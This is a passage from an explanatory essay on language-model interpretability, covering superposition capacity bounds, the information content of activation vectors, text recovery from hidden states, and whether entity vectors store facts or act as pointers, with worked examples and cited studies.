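2. The table comes from vectors with only d coordinates, so its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, then, every sufficiently large group of features includes a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
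3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that there must be a great many such pairs. Some probe therefore interferes with at least 2k different features.
4. At least k of those 2k features push the reading in the same direction. An input with exactly those k features active gives an error above ε.

For 300 active features out of a million, and ignoring constant factors, the formula for non-linear reading gives about 2,400 dimensions. The formula for linear reading, k² · log M, gives over 1.2 million, which can't be a real requirement because a million dimensions would already give every feature its own axis. The lower bound doesn't apply at these sizes either, because Garg and colleagues prove it under a condition that fails here. They are mainly interested in cases where k is comparable to log M, which would be about 14 active features. With k = 14, the two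 formulas give about 160 and 2,700 dimensions. The comparison is good evidence that the number of dimensions needed for linear reading grows quickly as more features are active, but it doesn't establish how wide Claude or GPT-3 has to be.

The worst case is also very unusual. Step 4 needs an input whose active features all interfere in the same direction, whereas the interference from 300 unrelated features mostly cancels. Vompa analyses this more typical case, with random directions and a set of active features chosen independently of them. Leaving out other sources of noise, a sufficient width is

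d = (2k/ε²) · ln(2M/δ)

where δ is the allowed chance that any of the M readings is off by more than ε. This grows with k instead of k². For 300 active features out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 46,000 dimensions, nearly four times GPT-3's width. At 12,288 dimensions the guarantee covers about 80 active features. This agrees fairly well with the earlier estimates, in which a threshold of 0.5 failed badly with 300 active features and worked well with 100.

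Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a probe with a ReLU can separate texts with a feature from texts without it, a threshold on the inner product can too. An ordinary SAE encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so Vompa argues that such SAEs can recover only what a linear reading can. A transformer with several layers could in principle use the step-by-step search instead, which would let it pack features more densely than an SAE could detect. Whether real models do this is an open question, but the possibility is another reason not to treat a missing latent as proof that the model lacks the feature.

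Neither kind of bound describes a real model closely. A network may not need accurate readings of all its features at once. GPT-3's feed-forward part computes 49,152 inner products per token in each layer, so it couldn't read out a million features one by one even without interference. A real model's directions also aren't random. Luisto measured the cosines between the starting vectors of different tokens in 13 language models and found averages from 0.02 to 0.53. The average was 0.27 in the smallest version of GPT-2, whereas random vectors of that width would typically have cosines around 0.04 in size, half of them negative. These are whole activation vectors, which may share many features, so their cosines don't measure the angles between individual feature directions, but they do show that we can't assume random geometry.

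### Separate vectors for writing and reading

Garg and colleagues call the direction that a feature adds to the activations its representation vector, as opposed to the probe vector that reads it. The earlier example of "cat" and "happy", whose directions have a cosine of 0.6, shows how the two can differ. In two dimensions we can write

cat = (1, 0), happy = (0.6, 0.8)

A text with 2 units of cat and 3 of happiness has the activation vector (3.8, 2.4). Its inner product with the cat direction is 3.8, almost double the correct value of 2. The probe (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happiness direction, so it gives 3.8 − 1.8 = 2. The probe (0, 1.25) gives 3 for happiness. Both features can be read exactly, even though their directions are far from perpendicular.

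With this correction, the cat probe has length 1.25, so it picks up 25% more noise from all the other features in the layer. This matters when 300 features are active at once, but not when the layer has only two, because there are no other features to add noise.

Feature directions therefore don't have to be nearly perpendicular for linear reading to work. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example. They take two nearly perpendicular vectors and add a large multiple of one to every representation vector and a large multiple of the other to every probe. If the multiple is 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the feature it reads. The readings still work, given enough width, because the added vectors barely affect them. So even if all the feature directions in a real model had large cosines with one another, as Luisto's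 token vectors often do, that alone wouldn't show that the features are hard to read.

Such arrangements need long vectors. When Garg and colleagues require every representation and probe vector to have a length close to 1, and allow only a small error, each probe points almost the same way as its feature and different features are nearly perpendicular, as in the simple picture. Noise puts some pressure on a network to keep its probes short, but their lengths don't have to be exactly 1.

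This means neither the encoder vector nor the decoder direction of the Einstein latent is the only "true" Einstein direction. The encoder vector may have to point somewhat away from the decoder direction so that the latent doesn't also respond to Bohr.

Overlaps also make it harder to trace what later layers do with a feature. If the Einstein direction happens to overlap slightly with the direction a later layer reads for sailing, the weights will connect Einstein to sailing even if the model doesn't use that connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one particular example.

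## How much information can one vector hold?

In a model as wide as GPT-3, the Einstein direction is a list of 12,288 numbers. A list that long can hold a lot of information, but picking out Einstein uses almost none of that capacity, so the length of the list doesn't explain why one direction can stand for a whole person.

How much information a vector holds depends on which of three quantities we mean, all measured in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and n bits can distinguish 2^n cases.

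A vector's *storage ceiling* is the number of bits used to store it. A vector of 12,288 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 196,608 bits, and no method can recover more information than that from it.

The *naming length* is the number of bits needed to specify which direction, or set of directions, is present in a vector, assuming the reader already has the dictionary.

*Usable information* is how much a vector reduces a particular reader's uncertainty about something, such as the text that produced it. The reader could be a probe, a later layer or another language model, and the amount depends on which one it is. For example, an encrypted letter has as many bits as the original, but someone without the key learns nothing about the message from it.

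### Why a person direction is cheap to name

A dictionary with 2^25 (33,554,432) entries is about the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. In a dictionary that size, 25 yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one entry, so naming the Einstein direction takes 25 bits, about one eight-thousandth of the storage ceiling.

The 12,288 coordinates don't add to this number of bits, because the reader can look them up in the dictionary. The earlier toy network had only two directions, so one bit is enough to specify which one is present, even if each had a million coordinates. Someone without the dictionary would need the coordinates themselves, which take up to 196,608 bits. But a model's weights already fit its directions, and only the choice of directions changes from one text to the next.

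The figure of 25 bits applies only if all entries are equally likely. More generally, observing an event with probability p gives log2(1/p) bits of information. If the Einstein latent is active on one token in a million, finding it active gives about 20 bits. In a biography of Einstein, where it might be active on half the tokens, finding it active would give only one bit.

Naumov (2019), in *On the Dimensionality of Embeddings for Sparse Features and Data*, points out that a single 32-bit number can identify any one of 20 million items. But that format would be very hard for a network to use. If Einstein were item 5 and Bohr item 7, adding them would give 12, the number of a third item. With thousands of coordinates, one vector can combine many directions, and a neuron can still read each of them approximately despite the interference.

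Activation vectors do contain many directions at once. If k of a dictionary's M entries are active, the number of possible sets is the binomial coefficient C(M, k), so the naming cost is at most

log2 C(M, k)

For 300 active entries out of 33,554,432, this comes to about 5,460 bits. Listing the entries one by one would take 300 × 25 = 7,500 bits, but about 2,040 of those would record their order, which is irrelevant here. Storing each entry's strength at 16 bits adds 4,800 bits, for a total of about 10,260, which is still only 5% of the storage ceiling.

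The number of active entries matters much more than the size of the dictionary. In Naumov's figures, choosing 100 items from a million takes 1,324 bits. Choosing 100 from 100 million takes 1,989 bits, while choosing 1,000 from a million takes 9,958.

These are upper limits, which apply when every set of entries is equally likely. Real features tend to occur together, so fewer bits are needed in practice. Short texts need even fewer, because the model's weights and the tokens so far fully determine an activation vector. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a seven-token phrase ending in "Albert Einstein" carries at most 119. Someone who has the weights can compute the whole entity vector from those 119 bits, including which 300 directions are active and how strongly.

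### Networks that pass on only a few codes

In an ordinary network, the naming cost isn't a strict limit on what a layer can pass on, because strengths vary continuously and an SAE leaves a remainder. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built networks in which it is. They inserted codebooks, typically of 10,000 vectors called codes, into language models and trained the models further. For each token, the codebook replaces a layer's output with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosines with that output. A code is either in the sum or not, with no strengths in between. The most that can get through is therefore log2 C(10,000, k) bits, which Tamkin and colleagues compare with the storage ceiling of a vector of 1,024 numbers:

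| What passes through | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers of 16 bits | 16,384 |
| 1,024 numbers of 4 bits | 4,096 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 |

One code out of 10,000 costs 14 bits whether the codes have 1,024 coordinates or 12,288.

A one-layer model trained on children's stories lost no accuracy under this limit. With 100 codes after its feed-forward part, it predicted 59.5% of next tokens correctly, compared with 59.3% for a version with further training but no codebook. The accuracy of a 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles dropped from 50.5% to 42.5% with 100 codes per layer. So 804 bits per layer seem to be enough for simple stories but not for an encyclopedia. The codebooks restrict only what each layer adds to the residual stream. The running sum bypasses them, so by the last layer a token's activation vector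 can contain well over 804 bits.

### One vector and 1,568 tokens of text

A single vector can carry far more information if it is chosen for that purpose. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a language model could reproduce from one vector. They placed a trainable vector before the text, where a token's starting vector would normally go, and kept the model's weights fixed.

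The vector begins with random values. At each step, the model predicts every token of the text from the vector and the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the vector to make the correct tokens more likely. Training stops when the model predicts every token correctly, or after 5,000 steps. Each text needs its own vector, and a long text can take 10 to 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

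Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights and a width of 4,096, could reproduce passages of 1,568 tokens from books. The researchers tested a fixed series of lengths, with 50 texts at each, and counted a length as a success if the model got over 99% of the tokens right. They gave the model the correct earlier tokens each time, so one mistake couldn't throw off the rest of the text. The next length was 2,048, so the true limit is between 1,568 and 2,048 tokens.

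The model deserves part of the credit for this result, because it can guess many of the words in a novel from the words before them. To separate the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues measured the information gain:

information gain = H(text without the vector) − H(text with the vector)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Each token adds log2(1/p) bits to H, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The information gain measures usable information, which here means information the language model can use to predict the text.

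Llama-3.1-8B might have seen the books in training. The researchers therefore also used fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024 and strings of random words, with these results:

| Text | Longest length reproduced, in tokens | Extra tokens predicted correctly thanks to the vector | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
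| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

A vector's capacity is better expressed in bits than in tokens. The longest text the model can reproduce from one vector is half as long for random words as for text from a novel, but the information gain hardly changes. Information gain is the number of bits the vector removes from the text's total cross-entropy. Without the vector, the model's cross-entropy is about 3 bits per token on a novel and nearly 6 on random words, so the same number of bits covers about half as many tokens. The model reproduces a text perfectly when the text's total cross-entropy is below the vector's limit. For longer or less predictable texts that exceed the limit, the vector still removes roughly the same number of bits and leaves the rest.

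A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can store at most 65,536 bits. The information gain is about 7% of this limit. Kuratov and colleagues also convert the limit into tokens by dividing it by the 17 bits that an arbitrary token can carry, which gives about 3,860 tokens. The vector for a book passage reaches 28% of that token limit. The 28% figure overstates how much of the capacity is used, because it counts every correct token as 17 bits, including tokens that were easy to guess.

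The result is also less impressive as file compression than "1,568 tokens in one vector" sounds. The text takes up about 80% as much space as the vector, and ordinary compression programs would shrink it to about half that size.

How much information a vector can hold depends heavily on the model that reads it. Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-1B, two openly available models, have the same width (2,048) and vocabulary size, so their vectors have the same maximum capacity. Yet the information gain on books was 793 bits for Pythia-1.4B and 1,901 bits for OLMo-1B. For a larger Pythia model with a wider vector, it was only 740 bits.

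This is strong evidence about how much a vector can hold, but weak evidence about what a model normally stores. The researchers found each vector by searching for it, and there is no reason to think the model would produce it from ordinary text. The vectors also don't behave like features. When the researchers repeated the search for the same 64-token text from different random starting values, they got very different vectors, with cosine similarities that were almost never above 0.8 and often no higher than those between vectors for different texts. Mixtures of two successful vectors for the same text produced errors. The Einstein direction, by contrast, is a single direction that appears in many texts, and its strength can vary.

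### Recovering text from a model's own vectors

Researchers can test what vectors contain in ordinary use by trying to recover the text that produced them. Early work used embeddings, which are vectors that a separate encoder model computes to summarise a text, usually for search. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, which guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding and repeatedly revises the guess to bring the two embeddings closer together. Nobody optimised the original embeddings for the experiment, but encoders are designed to summarise a text in one vector, while a language model's activations only have to help it predict what comes next. Vec2Text also looks for a close match instead of an exact one, so its answers are approximate.

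In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much closer to the case of an entity vector. They took the activation vector at the last token of a short Wikipedia passage, from a single layer of a language model. They trained an adapter, a small network that converts this vector into inputs for a second language model, which writes a reconstruction of the passage. They trained the adapter on 640,000 passages and kept the second model's weights fixed.

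Reconstructions of 16-token passages contained roughly half of the original tokens. Their average scores on a measure of word overlap, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models. One passage introduced a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film and mentioned 18 films. Its reconstruction had the right award but the wrong ceremony (the 80th) and the wrong number of films (14).

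The second model must have gotten much of its information from the vectors, rather than only guessing what Wikipedia passages usually look like. When the researchers trained an adapter on vectors paired with unrelated passages, its performance collapsed.

Longer passages were harder to reconstruct. With Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64, although the reconstructions usually still had the right topic. Sentence structure was easiest to recover around layer 10, and names and other entities around layer 15.

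This is good evidence that one natural vector can contain a lot of usable information about the preceding text. The adapter doesn't have to match the vector exactly, so moderate rounding shouldn't matter much. The result is a lower bound, because a better reader might recover more.

How much more could there be? According to Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, all of it. They prove that in a standard transformer, different texts almost certainly have different activation vectors at their last token. The argument has three steps:

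1. Take any two texts and consider the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. The function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a vanishingly small set of them.
2. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two texts the same vector.
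3. Ordinary training moves the weights smoothly, and the probability that it moves them into that vanishingly small set is also zero.

The researchers also compared the vectors of 100,000 texts in several models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. They conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the information is still in the vector.

That conclusion is correct in theory but can be misleading in practice. The proof requires only that two vectors differ, even if only in the tenth decimal place, and a later layer or a probe may be unable to use a difference that small. The proof also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and at 16 bits each, there are fewer possible vectors than possible texts once the texts are longer than about 3,860 tokens. The model accepts much longer texts, so some different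 texts must share the same stored vector, even if nobody ever finds such a pair.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, works out how much precision is necessary. Rounding can't make any two vectors in a sample identical if the gap between neighbouring allowed values is less than

m/√d

where m is the smallest distance between two vectors in the sample and d is the width. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two texts that Nikolaou and colleagues found were 0.129 apart. With a width of 4,096, any gap below 0.129/64, or about 0.002, is therefore safe for that sample. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found that rounding every coordinate to 8 bits never made two texts identical. At 4 bits it did in a small number of cases, mostly in the later layers.

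So far, exact recovery has relied on more than one vector. Nikolaou and colleagues introduce an algorithm that uses the activation vectors at every token of the text. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token and moves on to the second. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vectors without error. The algorithm also works with imperfect vectors, as long as the error in each is less than half the distance between the vectors of the two closest candidates. The researchers write that a text can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but they leave the design of an efficient method to future work.

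Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, similarly recovered 10-token texts from GPT-2 using one natural vector per token at full precision. They recovered the whole text in 66.9% of cases with their standard settings, and in 97.5% with a longer search over more candidates. Most errors were in common function words, while words with more content were nearly always correct. When a recovery succeeded, running the recovered text through the model reproduced the original vectors with a squared error of about 10^−11.

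These exact recoveries show less about how much a single vector can hold than they seem to. At each step the algorithm already has the earlier tokens and needs to choose only one more from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. Identifying that token takes less than 16 bits, while each vector in the smallest version of GPT-2 contains 768 numbers. The reconstructions by Zhao and colleagues are much less accurate, but they are better evidence because a single vector must supply information about the whole passage.

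### The Einstein direction and his entity vector

The storage ceiling is the only large figure for the Einstein direction, and it is just as large for a direction that represents nothing. Identifying the direction takes 25 bits, and if a reader can also distinguish 256 levels of strength, that adds 8 more. So learning which direction is present and how strongly can't, on average, reduce uncertainty about the text by more than 33 bits. A model may then write pages about Einstein, but whether those facts come from the vector or the weights is a separate question.

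All three quantities can be large for his entity vector. Its storage ceiling is the same 196,608 bits. Identifying its 300 active directions can take up to 5,460 bits, or about twice that if their strengths are included. The usable information depends on the text before the name. It can't exceed 119 bits after a seven-token phrase but can be much greater after a long passage.

Much of that information may be about the rest of the text, such as the marble in "a marble bust of Albert Einstein", rather than about Einstein.

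## Are the facts about a person in the vector or in the weights that read it?

Suppose a population register lists Albert Einstein under the number 1,456,596. The number contains no facts about him, and his birthplace can't be calculated from its digits. But a clerk who has the register can use the number to look up everything on file. If the clerk has Einstein's dossier instead, the facts are in the dossier itself, with one page for his birthplace, another for his profession and so on, and the clerk only has to turn to the right page.

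An entity vector could be a pointer or a description. If it is a pointer, it identifies the person, and the weights that read it supply the facts. If it is a description, it already contains the facts, and later weights only select the one relevant to the text. On both views the facts ultimately come from the weights, because the model computes the vector afresh for each text. The views differ on whether the facts come from the weights that build the vector or the weights that read it.

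We can test whether a person's vector contains the facts or is only an arbitrary identifier that the weights use to look them up. Suppose we train a probe to read birthplaces from the vectors of 1,000 people and then try it on someone new. If the vectors are arbitrary identifiers, the probe will fail, because what it learned about the other vectors doesn't apply to the new one. If the vectors encode facts in the same format for everyone, it should succeed. We should then also be able to change one fact in a vector without changing the others, whereas changing part of an identifier would give us a different person or nobody. Storing the facts in the vector also takes more space. With 4,096 people, 16 facts about each and 4,096 possible answers per fact, an identifier takes 12 bits and a person's facts take 16 × 12 = 192 bits.

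### Small networks that learn each solution

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts about 4,096 subjects, using up to 16 relations analogous to "birthplace" or "profession". The answer for each combination of subject and relation was random, so the networks could only memorise. Training could adjust each subject's starting vector in one version, while in the other the researchers froze these vectors at random values.

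The networks with adjustable vectors learned to store the facts about each subject in its starting vector. For each relation, a linear map could read the answers from these vectors, even for subjects that the researchers had left out when fitting the map. The researchers then gave every subject new random facts, wrote these into the starting vectors and left the rest of the network unchanged. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly, so its feed-forward part had evidently learned to select the requested fact from the vector, whatever that fact was.

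With frozen vectors, the linear maps did no better than chance on the starting vectors, and the facts had to be in the weights. Both versions could memorise everything if wide enough. For 16 relations, a width of 128 was enough with adjustable vectors, while frozen ones needed 512.

When the researchers made the dossier networks too narrow, 78–84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, as if we asked for Einstein's profession and got his birthplace. In these cases, the network had identified the right subject but couldn't separate the facts about it.

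A person's vector also can't hold the answer to every question about them. "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" takes two steps, and with R relations and k steps there are R^k such questions about each subject. Ten relations and three steps give 1,000. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that to answer such questions in a single pass, a network needs either very wide vectors or a large lookup table in its weights. It needs neither if it can write out the wife's name first and then use her vector for the next step.

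Ordinary training can store the facts in either the vector or the weights that read it, depending on which it can adjust. In a large language model, training can adjust both, and the model has dozens of layers and learns facts that are far from random.

### Recalling Michael Jordan's sport

A language model given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should continue with "basketball". The standard account of how it does so has three steps and comes largely from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) and *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023).

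The starting vector for "Jordan" is the same whether the text is about the athlete, the country or the river. Attention heads in early layers therefore copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a model separates different bearers of the same name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama-2 7B rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. The model was given each sentence twice and the vector was taken from the second mention, so it could draw on words that came after the name, which isn't possible when the model reads a sentence only once.

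**Enrichment.** Feed-forward layers then add facts about the person to the vector at "Jordan". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised version, which we can put into numbers. Let m be the amount of "Michael" in the vector and j the amount of "Jordan", and let one neuron compute

max(0, m + j − 1.5)

For Michael Jordan, m and j are both 1 and the result is 0.5. For Michael Jackson or the River Jordan, only one is 1 and the result is 0. If the neuron's output weights point along the basketball direction, it adds that direction to the vector only when both names are present. Real models spread this work over many neurons that also do other things.

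**Extraction.** The model makes its prediction at the last token, "of". Attention heads in later layers copy the sport from "Jordan" to that token.

The first evidence for enrichment came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a prompt normally, then again with noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. During the noisy run, they restored individual activations from the normal run and checked which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the activations of feed-forward layers around the middle of the network, at the subject's last token, had a large effect.

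They then treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a register. It turns the layer's hidden numbers k into an output v, so Wk = v, where k identifies the subject and v carries the fact. To change the fact, we need a new matrix that turns the same k into a new output v*. The simplest one is

W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ/|k|²

Multiplying W′ by k gives v + (v* − v) = v*. For someone else, with hidden numbers k₂, the output shifts by (v* − v) times (k · k₂)/|k|². If k and k₂ overlap, part of the edit therefore carries over to the wrong person. To reduce this interference, Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, computed k for 10,000 entities, found the components that nearly all of them share (being a proper noun, for example) and removed these before editing.

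If Meng and colleagues are right about W, both views are true of the same layer, because the vector entering it needs only to identify the person, while the vector leaving it contains a fact about him.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a pretrained model looks up which sport an athlete plays. They found five feed-forward layers that did most of this lookup. Given only the sum of the vectors for an athlete's name tokens, these layers produced a vector from which a linear probe could read the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. The researchers ruled out some simple explanations of what the neurons were doing but didn't find a full one.

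### Revisions to the three steps

Later work has kept this outline but complicated nearly every part of it. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several independent mechanisms contribute additively to the answer. Some of these mechanisms don't go through enrichment at the name. When the relation comes after the name, as in the Jordan prompt, attention can carry the person's identity to later tokens, where deeper layers can look up the fact, which is what the pointer view describes.

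Models also differ in how much they rely on attention and feed-forward layers. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at the last subject token in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on early attention in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the attention part of the first layer gave a recovery score of 0.24, compared with 0.78 for the next eight feed-forward layers and 0.94 for both together. This makes sense if the feed-forward layers can't look up the right person until attention has combined the parts of the name.

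*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) gives the most detailed revision. The researchers used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To find out when the name's vector needs no further processing, they copied its value at one layer into every later layer at that position, which stopped it from changing. Llama 3.1 8B could still answer correctly with the vector fixed from layer 4.6 of 32 on average, and Qwen3 8B from layer 8.0 of 36.

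They then looked for the smallest set of layers, or path, that could produce this vector. To test whether a layer was necessary, they bypassed it and substituted activations from a prompt about somebody else, such as Bill Gates. No single layer could produce the vector alone. The average path had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector, and 79% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer. About 80% of cases also had a second, longer path that ended much deeper in the network. It is unclear whether the models ever use these backup paths when nobody intervenes.

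In one of their tests, they kept the finished vector in all later layers but replaced the name's earlier vectors with those of the other person. Llama then gave the wrong answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Information from the name's earlier vectors must have already reached other tokens, so the finished vector wasn't a simple dossier from which the model read all the facts.

The redundancy may explain why the best place to edit a fact often isn't where causal tracing locates it, as Hase and colleagues (2023) found. *Factual Association*, a course page from Bau Lab, which took part in the original study, acknowledges that many facts involve several layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at any step the computation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

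Some results still suggest that models use something like an identity number for an entity. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports candidate "entity cells" in the early layers of seven models, neurons that respond consistently to prompts about one entity. The researchers tested whether suppressing such a neuron impairs recall about its entity and whether activating it can restore recall. The effects were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker and less consistent in the other six models. A neuron that could trigger recall of many facts about one person would be a pointer to those facts, but so far only one model provides good evidence of this.

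### Recovering a name from one vector

Both views require the vector to identify the person. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this by having a model write out a name using only the vector of the name's last token. They took the vector from some layer and inserted it at the input in place of a token, together with a trained vector that served as the instruction to write the name. The instruction vector was the same for every name, so it couldn't have stored the names.

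The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Most names in the test had two or three tokens, so the model had to recover "Albert" from the position of "Einstein". For comparison, the researchers trained another instruction vector on random three-token sequences from the same texts, and the best model, Microsoft's Phi-2, recovered only 9% of them. Its vectors evidently store names without keeping a general record of the last few tokens.

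How often a name appeared in a large collection of training text mattered more than how many tokens it had. For frequent names, the last token's vector was usually enough. When the researchers also gave Phi-2 the original text, so that it could copy the name, its score rose to 93%. A rare name doesn't have to fit into one vector, because attention can retrieve it from the earlier tokens. For little-known people, part of the "pointer" may therefore be a way of finding the name in the text.

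The 65% figure is a low estimate in one respect, since writing "New York City" for "NYC" counted as a failure. It also doesn't favour either view, because a vector that only identifies a person and one that also contains facts about them would both pass the test.

Morand and colleagues turned the method into a tool, the Entity Lens, which generates a name from the vector at any token. When they applied it to "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in the last layer of Phi-2, it produced "Paris" at "Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark", though the text contains neither name. But the tool always produces something, so a name it generates needs support from another test. At the input layer, for example, it produced "U.S. News & World Report" from the vector for "The", which contains only the word itself.

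Hochman and colleagues tried a related method on the layers that their models needed for recall. It recovered the full name from at least one of these layers in only 13% of Llama's main paths and 9% of Qwen's. The method used a fixed prompt instead of a trained instruction, which may have made it less sensitive. Still, the models often got the fact right without passing through a state from which anyone could read the name.

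### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found SAE latents that indicate whether a model knows anything about an entity. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each latent, they took the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown ones.

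Some latents were active almost only on one group, across all four categories. In the smaller model, the best "known" latent was active on "LeBron James" and the film "12 Angry Men". The best "unknown" latent was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Such latents separated the groups best from about layer 9 onwards.

The researchers then steered the chat version of the model, which often declines to answer questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name and at the tokens that end the question made it refuse nearly every time, including when asked where LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly less common, and in one case the model answered that Wilson Brown was a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

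These interventions were about twice as long as the activation vector, so they put the model in a very unusual state. In a second test that avoids this problem, the researchers changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals dropped sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

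The "known" latent seems to work partly through extraction. The attention heads that copy facts out of a name's vector attend more to known names. Adding the "known" direction increased this attention, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced it, even for famous names. But turning on the "known" latent gave the model no facts about Wilson Brown, so it made some up. The facts about a real player must come from something other than this latent.

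### Reading and changing one fact at a time

If entity vectors are dossiers with a common layout, the same simple operation should turn to the same page in each of them. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that for many relations it does. The operation has the form

object vector ≈ W · subject vector + b

with one matrix W and one constant vector b for each relation. Morand and colleagues repeated the experiment with landmarks and their countries. They fitted the map on just 50 pairs, and for 74% of the other landmarks, the model wrote the right country from the resulting vector. They used only facts that the model could already answer.

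Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover but the person's country harder to recover. This suggests that the name and the facts about the person are represented partly separately, and that the facts are concentrated at the last token.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran a larger test on five language models, with people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from a subject's vector to the vector that the model uses to output the answer, then tested the map on subjects left out of the fitting. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, the right answer ranked first in the model's whole vocabulary 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The map can't have stored facts about subjects it wasn't fitted on, so their vectors must carry the answer and can't be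 pure pointers.

RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), measures how well a method can change one fact without disturbing the others. Suppose a method identifies part of a city's vector as holding its continent. We replace that part of the vector for Paris with the same part of the vector for Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Asia and still say that people there speak French. A method scores well only if the model gets both right. In tests on Llama-2 7B, the best results came from a method that searched for directions that met both goals, and it did better than methods that looked at individual neurons. So we can separate the facts in a vector to some extent, but we have to search for the right directions.

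Park and colleagues change a fact using only two directions. Suppose we want a model to output "Apple" instead of "Google" as the developer of the browser Chrome. They look for a direction w₁ that raises the probability of "Apple" and a direction w₂ that raises the probability of "Google". They then swap the amounts of the two in the vector at "Chrome", so a vector with 1 unit along w₁ and 5 along w₂ ends up with 5 and 1. Across three models, their full method preserved unrelated facts much better than earlier methods did. However, they found the directions by searching for whatever made the model answer "Apple", so w₂ may not be the direction in which the model originally stored "Google".

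### What word associations alone can do

Even a probe that works on people it wasn't trained on may be detecting something other than the fact we think it is. In the best-known example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures from the vectors that Llama-2 models produced for their names. The probes explained 79–84% of the variance in year of death, which the researchers took as evidence that the models had learned something like a timeline.

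Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, and no network processes the name. Averages of the static vectors for the words in a name explained 42–57% of the variance. These can't tell two people with the same name apart, so Barenholtz also used static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which reflect the words around links to each article. The results on the figures who had such a vector were:

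| What the probe read | Share of variance in year of death | Median error, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 54% | 175 |
| Static vector for the person's article | 80% | 109 |
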